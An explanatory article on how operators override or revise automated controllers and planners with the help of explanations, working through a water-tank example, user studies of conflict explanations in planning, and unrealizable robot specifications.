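# How operators change automated controllers on the basis of explanations, and who answers for the changes

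## Controllers, goals, plants and what an operator can change

An automated controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and chooses actions to keep the system behaving as people want. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the computers that control chemical factories. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a chiller, a reactor, a robot or a power network, and call the person who supervises the controller the operator.

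Operators usually change a controller over time, because equipment wears out, energy prices move, or an old limit turns out to be stricter than necessary. To make a sensible change, they need to know why the controller acts as it does, so researchers have tried to build controllers that come with explanations of their rules and choices. After reading an explanation, an operator may override a single action or make a revision, meaning a lasting change to the goals, limits, rules or equipment. A revision can improve the plant's performance, but it can also invalidate a safety proof based on the earlier design, and then somebody has to answer for the result. The consequences depend largely on what the operator changed, as the example of a water tank shows.

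### A tank with two rules

A controller and its plant form a feedback loop in which the controller repeatedly measures the plant and acts on it. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) describes a small loop of this kind, in which a pump fills a tank. The water rises by 1 inch per second while the pump runs and falls by 2 inches per second while it is off. The controller has two rules: signal the pump to stop when the rising level passes 10 inches, and to start when the falling level passes 5 inches. Each signal takes effect after 2 seconds. The goal is to keep the level between 1 and 12 inches.

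The delay explains why the rules use 5 and 10 when the limits are 1 and 12:

- lowest level = start level − (2 seconds × rate of fall) = 5 − 4 = 1 inch
- highest level = stop level + (2 seconds × rate of rise) = 10 + 2 = 12 inches

Alur and colleagues proved the result by computing every state that the tank and its controller can reach and checking that none lies outside the limits. Their program took 0.4 seconds. They also showed that no algorithm can answer every such question for the wider class of systems that includes the tank. The guarantee leaves no margin, because the water reaches both limits in every cycle. If the real delay were 2.5 seconds, the level would swing between 0 and 12.5 inches.

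### Computing a controller for a plant and a goal

The design step fits in one line:

K = Synth(P, G)

Here P is a model of the plant, including its rates and delay; G is the goal and its constraints, in this case "the level always stays between 1 and 12 inches"; and K is the resulting controller. Synth may be an engineer working by hand or an algorithm. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) gives the algorithmic version of the problem, which is to find a controller that satisfies the specification when run with the given plant, or establish that none exists. The standard method combines the plant model and the specification into a game between the controller and everything outside its control, then searches for a strategy that lets the controller win whatever the other side does.

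Some goals must be met in full, while others need only be met as closely as possible. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) separate the problems of finding any behaviour that meets the specification, finding the optimal behaviour that meets it, and coming as close as possible when full satisfaction may be impossible. They also note that in many real settings the model is only approximate, or missing. A guarantee from Synth is a theorem about P, so it holds for the real tank only as far as P describes the tank.

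Running Synth again after a change may take little time or produce no controller at all. *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (2021) reports 31 seconds for a controller that keeps two coupled tanks within a fixed band, and 95 seconds for one that makes a single tank recover whenever its level drops too low. The tool could not handle two tanks with a recovery goal, so an operator of the two-tank plant who also asked for recovery would have got no controller.

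### Five ways to intervene

The guarantee covers K, P and G together. If an operator changes any of them, the old proof no longer applies, and someone has to show that the new system is safe, even though it may be just as safe as the old one. The table applies the two formulas above to several changes. It assumes that water drains at a steady 2 inches per second, so one pump supplies 3 inches per second and two identical pumps supply 6.

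| Case | Start signal (in) | Stop signal (in) | Lowest level (in) | Highest level (in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 5 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Both signals raised by 1.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Start signal raised, stop signal kept | 8 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Stop signal moved to 11 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 13 |
| Second pump, original rules | 5 | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| Second pump, recomputed rules | 5 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

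An override replaces one action and does not change P, G or the rules, so K needs no recomputation. However, the proof covers only runs in which K chose every action. Suppose the operator holds the pump off by hand and returns control when the level is at 4 inches and falling, with no start signal on its way. This state never occurs when K chooses every action, so the proof does not cover it. K signals the pump at once, but the signal takes 2 seconds, and the tank is empty when the pump starts.

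Changing a setpoint, the target value of some quantity, changes G. In the original design the level averages 6.5 inches. An operator who wants an average of 8 might raise both signals by 1.5 inches, which gives the right average but breaks the upper limit. Recomputing K for the new goal leaves the stop signal where it was and raises the start signal to 8. The pump then starts more often and wears faster, because a full cycle lasts 12 seconds instead of 16.5. Changing an objective weight also changes G. If K minimises a weighted sum of level error and pump starts, a new weight makes different switching levels optimal, and K must be recomputed. Some controllers do this automatically because they solve their optimisation again at every step. Designers can also prove a guarantee that covers every setpoint in a given range.

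Tightening a constraint can break a controller's guarantee, but loosening it cannot. If the operator tightens the upper limit from 12 to 11 inches, the old controller violates it in every cycle, and K must be recomputed with a stop signal no higher than 9. If the operator loosens the limit to 14, the old guarantee still holds, because water that never passes 12 inches never passes 14. Only a recomputed K can use the extra room, and the water may then routinely reach levels that the earlier proof excluded. Whether that is acceptable depends on why someone chose 12, and neither K nor the proof contains that reason.

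Editing a rule changes the controller K directly. Running Synth again would overwrite the edit, so the operator must instead verify that the edited K still meets the goal G with the same plant P. For example, moving the start signal from 5 to 6 inches is harmless, but an equally small edit, moving the stop signal from 10 to 11 inches, overfills the tank.

Changing the configuration, meaning which equipment is connected and how it runs, changes P. With a second pump, the water rises at 4 inches per second and reaches 18 inches under the original rules. Under the recomputed rules, the controller sends the stop signal at 4 inches as the water rises and the start signal at 5 inches as it falls. A stop level below the start level looks like a typing error, but an operator who "corrected" it by swapping the numbers would make the water level swing between 0 and 13 inches. With one pump and the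 original rules, opening a bypass that drains another inch per second empties the tank before the pump can start.

Some controller designs include explicit assumptions about the equipment. *DCSYNTH* (2017) gives the example of a mine pump whose controller must keep the water from becoming dangerous and must never run the pump during a methane leak. The guarantee about the water holds only under stated assumptions, including one about the pump's capacity. Anyone who fits a weaker pump can at least see which assumption no longer holds.

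Replacing one controller with another carries its own risk. If the second pump and its new rules take over while the tank is at 8 inches and rising, the stop signal goes out immediately, but the level still reaches 16 inches. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), which concerns drones whose goals change in flight, therefore adds a separate safety requirement for the transition and computes the new controller's starting state from the old one's current state.

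Finkbeiner and colleagues note that changing the plant model currently requires synthesizing the controller again from scratch. They instead compute a "universal" controller from the specification alone and attach a condition on the plant to each possible output. Adapting the controller to a particular plant means checking those conditions. The method works for safety specifications, which require that something bad never happens, and for plants on which a solution exists. More generally, Tumova and colleagues say that keeping guarantees while the environment, the robot's abilities or the task change remains a central open challenge.

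### What counts as an explanation

In the simplest case, the explanation is the controller. The machine executes the tank's two rules, so reading them is reading K itself. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) sketches a larger example, a system that lets cars through a narrow stretch of road one direction at a time. Each scenario in its program includes a sentence of explanation, such as that a car must wait because a priority vehicle has registered, and the same scenarios can serve as the final code.

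People often explain an opaque controller, such as a large neural network, by fitting an approximation afterwards, such as a few readable rules or a ranking of the measurements that seem to matter most. Researchers call this post-hoc explanation. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (2026) objects that methods which score each input's contribution are not guaranteed to describe the model's internals correctly or to agree with the physics of the plant. It instead proposes finite-state machines, whose transitions an engineer can trace and check before use. The objection is sound, but the evidence for finite-state machines is still modest, as it comes from a simulated two-room smart home and archived data from a district heating network.

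An explanation can also be about the goals. Suppose an operator sets three goals: the level never falls below 4 inches, it never rises above 9 inches, and the start signal is lower than the stop signal. With one pump and a 2-second delay, a controller can meet any two of these goals but not all three. The explanation can list the conflicting goals and leave the operator to choose which one to give up.

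An explanation can also answer a "why not?" question, such as why the controller doesn't stop the pump at 11 inches. The answer is that the level would then reach 13 inches. Such an answer compares the controller's choice with the operator's alternative, and it is useful before a revision because it gives the consequence of the change the operator is considering.

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the controller's action. It need not be complete, and a full report of everything a system did would help few people. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) describes explanations as moving between comprehensibility and completeness. Unlike an incomplete explanation, an unfaithful one gives the wrong reason for an action, but it can still match past data. Suppose a learned controller starts the pump based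 on the tank's level but stops it after 9 seconds. In the original tank, the pump always starts at 1 inch, so the level is always 10 inches when it stops. A rule fitted to the records would be "stop at 10 inches", and it would match every cycle.

The operator now raises the start signal to 8 inches, which the table shows to be safe. The pump starts at 4 inches and runs for 9 seconds, and the stop signal goes out at 13 inches. Two seconds later the water is at 15 inches, three above the limit. The fitted rule predicted the plant well enough before the change, but a revision takes the plant outside what the records cover, where the difference between the level and the running time begins to matter.

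Even a faithful explanation can mislead by omission. "Stop at 10 inches" accurately describes the original controller, but an operator who knows that the limit is 12 might conclude that two inches are wasted. The explanation omits the delay, which belongs to P and appears in neither rule. An operator revising the controller therefore needs both the rules and the assumptions behind them. Few systems provide both. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves and found mostly concepts, few practical implementations, and no standard way of evaluating the explanations.

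### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop approves each action before the controller carries it out. A human on the loop watches the controller act and steps in when something seems wrong. Approval takes time, and the plant keeps changing while the operator decides, so approval can be less safe than it sounds. If an operator needs 5 seconds to approve the stop signal, the tank reaches 17 inches. Operators of fast processes therefore tend to be on the loop.

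*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes why operators struggle to take over from automated controllers. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, which may come with little support. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong and needs more skill than usual, but manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves both fade without use. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

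Monitoring an automated controller is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A working controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as when a pump runs longer and longer to make up for a growing leak. And if the computer is used because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no obvious standard for judging those decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, adds to the difficulty. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend this criticism to the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, which can worsen the problem they are meant to solve.

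Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and industrial experience, not from a new experiment, and some of its examples are anecdotes. Bainbridge argues that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that they can follow, even if this makes it less technically efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the step where the disagreement begins. Bainbridge also observed that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed, but less effective under time pressure. Operators usually override a controller under such pressure, while a revision to the controller can often wait until someone has checked it against the plant model.

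## Choosing between conflicting goals: planning studies with explanations

People running a haulage company or a space mission, or sharing a family car, can work out a plan before anything moves, so they have time to change their minds. Their program, a planner, takes a model of the possible actions, a starting state and a set of goals, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goals. In the notation of the tank example, the planner is Synth, the model and starting state are P, the goals are G, and the plan takes the place of K. A user who changes the goals runs the planner again and gets a plan that is valid for the same model. No outdated proof remains, so the hard part is deciding which goals to change.

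Usually there is too little fuel, time or money to achieve every goal. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give the example of a mission control centre, where one plan must satisfy researchers from different fields. People in this position rarely know all their preferences at the start. They work out what they are willing to give up by looking at plans and learning what they would have to sacrifice for each goal.

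### Planning in rounds

Eifler and Hoffmann built a tool for this process, which they call iterative planning, following a 2012 proposal by the planning researcher David Smith. Each round has four steps:

1. The user selects the goals that the next plan must achieve, known as the enforced goals.
2. The planner finds a plan that achieves all of them, or reports that none exists.
3. The user asks why the plan leaves out some other goal, or why there is no plan.
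4. The user selects a new set of enforced goals, and the next round begins.

The goals can concern how a plan unfolds as well as its result. In a delivery problem, for instance, a user may want one package to arrive before another, or the same truck to carry both. The actions and the starting state stay fixed, so the user can revise G but not P.

A user can't tell from a plan alone why a goal is missing. The goal may conflict with the enforced ones, or the planner may have left it out only because nobody asked for it. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) answer the user's question differently in each case. If adding the goal would leave no valid plan, the answer names what the user would have to give up, as in "Because then you cannot bring your kid to the music school." If the goal fits, the answer is that the planner can add it to the goals already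 enforced. If the enforced goals already rule out every plan, the answer lists the groups of them that conflict.

### Conflicts and corrections

To make these answers precise, let G be the full set of goals, and call a set of goals solvable if some plan achieves all of them.

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set C of goals that is unsolvable, although every smaller set made by dropping goals from C is solvable.
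- A minimal correction set is a set R of goals whose removal from G leaves a solvable set, although removing only part of R does not.

A correction set has to break every conflict, so the two notions are closely linked. A set "hits" a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. The argument then runs:

R is a correction
⇔ G without R is solvable
⇔ G without R contains no minimal unsolvable subset
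⇔ R hits every minimal unsolvable subset

The middle step relies on the fact that dropping a goal never makes a solvable set unsolvable, because the old plan still works. Any set that contains an unsolvable subset is therefore unsolvable. Conversely, every unsolvable set contains a minimal unsolvable subset, which can be found by dropping goals for as long as the set stays unsolvable. The minimal correction sets are thus exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) credits this result to Reiter (1987) and to Liffiton and Sakallah (2008), and adds that the minimal unsolvable subsets are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets.

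A set is minimal if every member is necessary, but two minimal corrections can differ in size. Eifler and Hoffmann's delivery example has two trucks with three units of fuel each, eleven goals and ten minimal unsolvable subsets. One subset combines the goal that the red truck avoids a certain road with the goal that the same truck carries packages 0 and 2. The ten subsets together imply that every correction drops at least four goals and that some minimal corrections drop five.

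A program can find one minimal unsolvable subset by deletion. *Why Not?* (2026), which concerns satellite schedules, uses this method. The program removes one constraint and tests the rest. If the rest is still infeasible, the program leaves that constraint out; otherwise it puts it back. After one pass through the list, the remaining constraints form a minimal conflict. Finding every conflict is harder, because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. The studies below computed all of them in advance, so the list of goals had to be fixed before anyone took part.

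Each notion suggests a way to repair an impossible request, and *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) offers both in a staffing tool. The user can resolve one unsolvable subset at a time, choosing what to relax each time, or start from a correction set that repairs everything at once. Starting from a correction set takes fewer decisions but gives the user less control, although the user can accept only part of a proposed correction. In a preliminary experiment, a few rounds of the one-at-a-time method were enough. The same notions reappear in later sections as the minimal cores of robot specifications and as conflicting limits in building cooling.

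### A family afternoon

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the definitions with a parent who has three goals: taking the children to their sports match, cooking dinner and going shopping. The match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1. The match and the cooking both take place in the evening, so the parent can do only one of them.

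| Goals enforced | Worth | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Match, cooking, shopping | 6 | No |
| Match, cooking | 5 | No |
| Match, shopping | 4 | Yes |
| Cooking, shopping | 3 | Yes |

The deletion method finds the conflict in three tests, each removing one goal. Without shopping, the other two goals are still unsolvable together, so shopping stays out. Cooking and the match are each solvable alone, so each goes back in after it is removed. The only minimal unsolvable subset is {match, cooking}. A correction must drop at least one of these two goals, so the minimal correction sets are {match} and {cooking}.

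If the values add up and none is negative, the best selection follows directly:

best total = value of all goals − value of the cheapest correction = 6 − 2 = 4

The parent should keep the match and the shopping and give up cooking, but the planner can't recommend this because it only has information about which goals conflict, not how much each one matters to the parent. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is that they would have to give up the match.

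People can choose between three goals without a program. The main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment was much larger. It had 19 activities, which allow more than half a million selections, with 224 minimal unsolvable subsets and 313 minimal correction sets. All the activities together were worth 37 points. The correction that lost the fewest points dropped six activities worth 10 points in total, leaving 27 points. One of the six was the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points, the most any activity was worth. A participant who started with the most valuable activities and added whatever still fitted would therefore have missed the best answer.

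### Planning with and without explanations

Eifler and Hoffmann first tried their tool on six planning researchers at Saarland University, using the delivery example. The three who could ask questions each scored 9 of 14 possible points, after 6.3 rounds on average. The other three averaged 7.3 points, or 8.5 excluding one person who gave up after five rounds. With so few people, the result only justifies running a larger study.

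Eifler and colleagues ran that study with crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. They used three planning problems and collected 100 usable runs on each, 50 from people who could ask questions and 50 from people who could not. In Transport, two trucks deliver packages with limited fuel. Parent's Afternoon is a larger version of the family example. In Rovers, a Mars rover collects data and must send it during certain time windows. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants had up to 30 minutes and earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that rose with the value of their best plan.

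The last three columns of the table give p-values for the difference between the group means. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Problem | Goals | Minimal unsolvable subsets | p after 9 min | p after 18 min | p after 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
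| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In Parent's Afternoon, people with explanations had a significant lead throughout. In Transport, the groups were level at first, but people with explanations had a significant lead from 15 minutes onwards, as those without explanations stopped improving. In Rovers, people with explanations started faster but the others caught up, and the difference was not significant. Eifler and colleagues suspect that Rovers was hard for people new to the tool. Among participants who had worked on an earlier problem, the advantage was larger but still not significant.

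Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they had asked no questions, but they couldn't do the same in the other group, which had no way to ask. This difference makes the results harder to interpret. According to a footnote on the exclusion rule, the dropout rate was 25% among first-time users and zero among people who came back for another problem.

The study thus compares people who chose to use the explanations with everyone who lacked them, including those who would not have bothered. Suppose that explanations have no effect at all, that 80 of every 100 people try hard and reach 80% of the maximum, and that the other 20 coast and reach 50%. The group without explanations then averages 74%. If the coasters in the explanation group are the ones who ask nothing, removing them raises that group's average to 80%, and a useless explanation appears to be worth six percentage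 points. (The bias could also run the other way, if the people who asked nothing were those who found the problem easy.)

Eifler and colleagues excluded people from both groups who had not worked meaningfully on the task, which should reduce the bias. But on the Transport problem, the group without explanations may have stopped improving either because its members lacked insight into the conflicts or because it still included people who had stopped trying. Analysing all participants in their randomly assigned groups would have avoided this ambiguity. The three results also overlap, since about half of the participants worked on all three problems, always in the same group. The study is decent evidence that people who use conflict explanations choose better, but weaker evidence about what happens when an organisation simply makes the explanations available.

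In the written comments, about 16% of the answers from people without explanations asked for something like the conflict information that the other group had. Another 14% asked about the model itself, for example whether a truck may return the way it came or leave a package for another truck to collect. A list of conflicting goals doesn't answer such questions, but which goals conflict depends on the answers. If the model wrongly forbids handing packages over, two goals that are compatible in reality will appear to conflict, and the user may give one up unnecessarily.

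### A chat interface against templates

Fouilhé and colleagues asked whether people do better when they can discuss the conflicts in ordinary language. They assigned 65 people to a menu of set questions with template answers and 66 to a chat interface. The menu covered six types of question, such as "why not?", "what if?" and "how?", which the researchers had collected from prospective users at a manufacturing company. In the chat version, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025) identified the type of question and the goals it concerned. A conventional algorithm supplied the conflicts and corrections. The language model put them into words, but the planning did not depend on it.

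| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Mean points, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean time (minutes) | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Mean number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Correlation between questions and points | 0.33 | −0.16 |

The difference of 0.3 points is not significant. Given the spread of the scores, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8, so a large benefit from chat is unlikely on this task. The chat group still gave higher average ratings on every item of the questionnaire, and the difference was significant for the two items on how helpful the explanations were.

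In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The correlation of 0.33 is significant but accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. It also doesn't show that asking questions raised scores, since motivated participants are likely to both ask more and search harder. The template group showed no significant correlation, perhaps because its answers were less useful or because many of its questions were routine clicks. The two groups' question counts are also hard to compare, because a chat user could ask whether any other goal would fit and the system would check every remaining goal. As a result, the average of 11.4 chat questions led to 41.7 queries.

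Fouilhé and colleagues excluded from both groups anyone who never used the explanations, so their comparison is fairer than the earlier one. They did not include a group without explanations, and relied on the 2022 study for the claim that conflict explanations help at all.

They also checked 100 of the chat questions by hand and found that the language model interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to a reply given without consulting the algorithm. They did not measure whether the final replies matched the computed conflicts. A reply that omits one of four conflicting goals, or changes "one of these" to "all of these", is unfaithful even if the algorithm's answer was right. A template avoids that risk, but with hundreds of conflicts it can produce a list too long to use.

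### Assigned points and real preferences

The participants in these experiments chose between goals they were given, rather than goals of their own. Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that assigning points to each goal contradicts their method's assumption that preferences are hard to elicit and don't fit into a single score. They assigned points anyway because lay participants have no stake in where a particular package goes, and without points there would be nothing to maximise and no way to tell a good plan from a bad one.

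Scoring the goals with points changes the task considerably. Eifler and colleagues note that existing algorithms can find the best plan directly once the values are fixed. The participants were therefore doing by hand what a program could have done, and their scores measured how well they searched. A mission planner who learns that one observation rules out six others may decide that observation matters less than everyone thought, or may ask for more fuel. Participants in the experiments could do neither, because the point values and the fuel were fixed.

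Professionals might benefit more or less than lay users. An experienced dispatcher may already know the main conflicts and gain little from a list of them. Fouilhé and colleagues, however, expect experts to ask more complex questions and get more out of a conversation. Experts are also better placed to notice when the model is wrong. And professionals have to answer for the plan they choose, whereas a crowd worker who picks a poor one loses a few pounds at most.

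*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025) describes a study in which 28 Terranova employees repaired faulty schedules with and without an explanation tool. A schedule counted as correct only if it passed the tool's own tests of feasibility and optimality. The participants were closer to the intended users than crowd workers are, but the experimenters had again decided in advance what a good schedule was.

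*U-Define* (2026) comes closer to studying real preferences. Its participants, who included a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience and an interior designer, gave a planner based on a language model both hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy, and soft ones, which it should satisfy where possible. They liked using soft constraints to shape a draft around their preferences. But they sometimes found that a plan did not satisfy these constraints, had to check it themselves, and did not fully trust soft constraints when choosing a final plan. Such users need to know which goals conflict, but they also want to be sure that the plan meets the goals they kept. A planner that enforces the selected goals exactly gives them this assurance, as far as its model is correct.

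### Comparing two plans

Conflict lists work only for goals that somebody has written down. People often object to something more specific in a plan, such as which robot carries a pallet. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions about them. In 151 of these, people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. An answer to this kind of question is called a contrastive explanation. The most common type of question was why an action was in the plan at all.

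The method turns the user's question into a constraint, φ, and adds it to the planning model, Π, which includes the goals. The planner then solves this restricted model, Π × φ. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original one and satisfies φ. The program checks the new plan against the original model, then shows it beside the original plan with the differences highlighted. The user can add another question to the restricted model, go back to an earlier one, or stop.

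To force an action into a plan, for example, the program adds to the model a marker that becomes true only when the action takes place, and makes this marker a goal. An ordinary planner can then solve the restricted model.

Krarup and colleagues use the example of a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go to shelf 6, and pallet 2 has to go from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time, and a robot has to prepare each shelf before a pallet arrives. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. The table shows what happens when the user questions this plan, and includes two cases from their journal text.

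| Question | Constraint added | Length of new plan (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original plan) | None | 20.0 |
| Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2? | Tom must load it | 23.5 |
| Why does Tom prepare shelf 1 so early? | Tom must do it at least 8 minutes later | 27.5 |
| Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13? | Jerry must do so | No plan exists |

In the new plan for the first question, Tom has to come back to shelf 6 for the pallet, and Jerry waits next door for 11 minutes, holding pallet 1, until the shelf is free. If Tom prepares shelf 1 late, as in the second question, Tom is standing in Jerry's way when the pallet arrives. Both questions seem reasonable at first, because Tom passes shelf 6 early on and nobody needs shelf 1 until near the end.

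The planner may answer a question literally without addressing what the user wanted to know. For example, when a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan has Tom prepare it and then continue as before, but nobody uses the shelf. The user learns little about whether shelf 4 could have been useful.

The comparison also depends on the planner, which does not always find the best plan. Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 restricted problems with randomly generated questions. On the harder problems, the added constraint often led to a shorter plan than the original, and in one case it shortened a plan of 256 time units by 85 time units. A user who questions a plan may therefore uncover a real weakness in it. But a longer alternative doesn't prove the user's idea was bad, because the planner may have missed a better way of carrying it out. In 86 of the 840 cases, the planner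 found no plan within the time limit, though one may exist.

For questions with no solution, such as the last one in the table, Krarup and colleagues' program doesn't explain why there is none. *Why Not?* covers this case by combining the two approaches. When an operator asks why a satellite schedule omits an order, the program forces the order into the schedule. If no schedule can then satisfy all the constraints, it uses the deletion method to find a minimal conflict. In one example, the order needs a particular imaging pass, which overlaps with one for a different customer. The operator then knows which order conflicts with the omitted one and can choose between them.

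Krarup and colleagues also ran a user study with 20 volunteers, who questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the questioning useful. Ten used the full program. The other ten saw the original and new plans side by side, without highlighted differences or costs. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and the second 3.7. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second.

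The reported p-value for this difference, about 0.0000001, is too small for a comparison of 20 people. The same test statistic with one score per person would give about 0.00003. The published figure makes sense if the test counted every questionnaire answer as a separate observation, although answers from the same person tend to be correlated. A difference in satisfaction is still likely, but both groups received contrastive plans, so the study shows the value of highlighting and cost information, not whether a second plan is better than no explanation. The study also did not score the plans that participants settled on. Several participants wanted more than a comparison, including the rules behind the plan and the reason for each action.

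## Robot tasks that no controller can guarantee

In the previous section's planning problems, only the plan's actions could change anything. A robot in a hospital or factory works among people, doors and other machines, so it needs a controller that can react to what its sensors detect. Reactive synthesis computes such a controller from a logical specification. The controller guarantees that the robot will meet its requirements as long as its surroundings behave as the specification assumes. If no such controller exists, the operator has to change the requirements, the robot or the assumptions. Changing the assumptions takes the least work because the robot and the building stay as they are. It is also the riskiest choice, because the guarantee no longer holds if the robot's actual surroundings don't match the new assumptions.

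### A game against the surroundings

A specification for reactive synthesis has the form:

environment assumptions ⇒ robot requirements

The environment is everything that the controller cannot command, including people. Both sides can contain starting conditions, rules that hold at every step, and events that must keep recurring. Engineers write them in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

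- □A means that A holds at every step.
- ○A means that A holds at the next step.
- □◇A means that A holds infinitely often, so however long one waits, A will hold again.

In the synthesis game, the environment sets the sensor readings at each step, and the robot then chooses a move. The synthesis program searches for winning positions, from which the robot can meet the specification whatever sequence of readings occurs, as long as the assumptions allow it. If the starting position is winning, the specification is realizable, and the robot's successful moves make up the controller. For unrestricted temporal logic, computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Robotics researchers therefore often use a restricted form called GR(1), for which the time grows polynomially with the number of game positions, although each additional on/off sensor can double that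 number.

Raman and Kress-Gazit's *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of specification that no controller can guarantee. An unsatisfiable specification fails in every environment. For example, no robot can start in the kitchen and always avoid the kitchen. An unrealizable specification fails because at least one permitted environment can make the robot fail, even if others would let it succeed. A robot told to follow a person and avoid the kitchen can do both until the person walks into the kitchen. A planner that knew the person's route could often find a plan, but a controller has to cope with every route that the assumptions permit.

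### Room 2 and the sensor

Suppose that a robot starts in room 1, next door to room 2, and has two requirements:

- □◇r2: the robot visits room 2 again and again.
- □(○sen ⇒ ¬○r2): the robot is never in room 2 while the sensor is on.

The robot cannot meet the specification if the sensor stays on forever. If the robot stays out, it never makes a visit, and if it goes in, it breaks the second requirement. The specification is satisfiable, since the robot would succeed if the sensor stayed off, but it is unrealizable, because no controller can guarantee success whatever the sensor does.

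An operator can repair the task by assuming □◇¬sen, meaning that the sensor is off infinitely often. The controller then only has to keep the robot in room 2 when the sensor is off and in room 1 when it is on, so the robot visits room 2 infinitely often. This works only if the robot can enter or leave room 2 in one step after reading the sensor.

A heavier robot might have to commit to entering one step before it arrives, because it cannot stop in time. The environment can then keep the sensor off until the robot commits and switch it on as the robot arrives. The sensor is still off infinitely often, so the assumption holds, but the robot must either break the second requirement or never visit. Only the plant model P has changed from the earlier case.

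| Robot | Assumption about the sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enters or leaves in one step | None | Unrealizable: the sensor stays on |
| Enters or leaves in one step | Off infinitely often | Realizable |
| Commits one step before arriving | Off infinitely often | Unrealizable: the sensor comes on as the robot arrives |
| Commits one step before arriving | Never on in the step after the robot commits | Realizable |

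### Cores and counterstrategies

Raman and Kress-Gazit use a similar example in a larger building. A robot starts at one end and must keep visiting a goal at the other. It must keep its camera on, and it must not enter room 5, which lies on the way, while it senses a person. If the person sensor stays on, the robot can move among the first four rooms forever without reaching the goal, a failure called livelock. In a deadlock, the robot has no legal move left. For example, it may be standing in room 5 when the sensor comes on, with one rule requiring it to leave and another requiring it to stay.

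An earlier analysis tool would have highlighted the goal and all the robot's safety rules, including the irrelevant one about the camera. Raman and Kress-Gazit narrow this to a minimal unsynthesizable core, which is a minimal set of requirements that no controller can guarantee under the given assumptions. Its counterpart in planning is a minimal unsolvable subset. In the example, the core contains the goal and the rule about room 5, but not the camera rule.

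The deletion method from planning also finds cores. It is reliable but can be slow, because the program has to solve the game again for each rule. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a faster method, which checks whether the robot can reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. If the limit is 8 steps or fewer, the explanation consists only of the map, because the goal is more than 8 steps away even for a robot that may enter room 5. If the limit is 9 or more, the explanation includes the rule about room 5. The shorter search gives an unfaithful explanation, because distance is not what prevents the robot from reaching the goal. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient, sound way to choose the limit in advance.

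Operators can also learn from a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to choose sensor readings that defeat the robot whatever it does. In the example, the counterstrategy is to keep the person sensor on. In general, the readings depend on the robot's moves, and the counterstrategy can be too large to read. Raman and Kress-Gazit's software therefore lets the user play the robot against the counterstrategy. In the "follow me" task, the simulated person enters the kitchen, and when the user tries to follow, the software blocks the move and displays the rule against entering the kitchen. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) looks for a simpler kind of counterstrategy, a short, fixed sequence of environment moves that defeats any controller.

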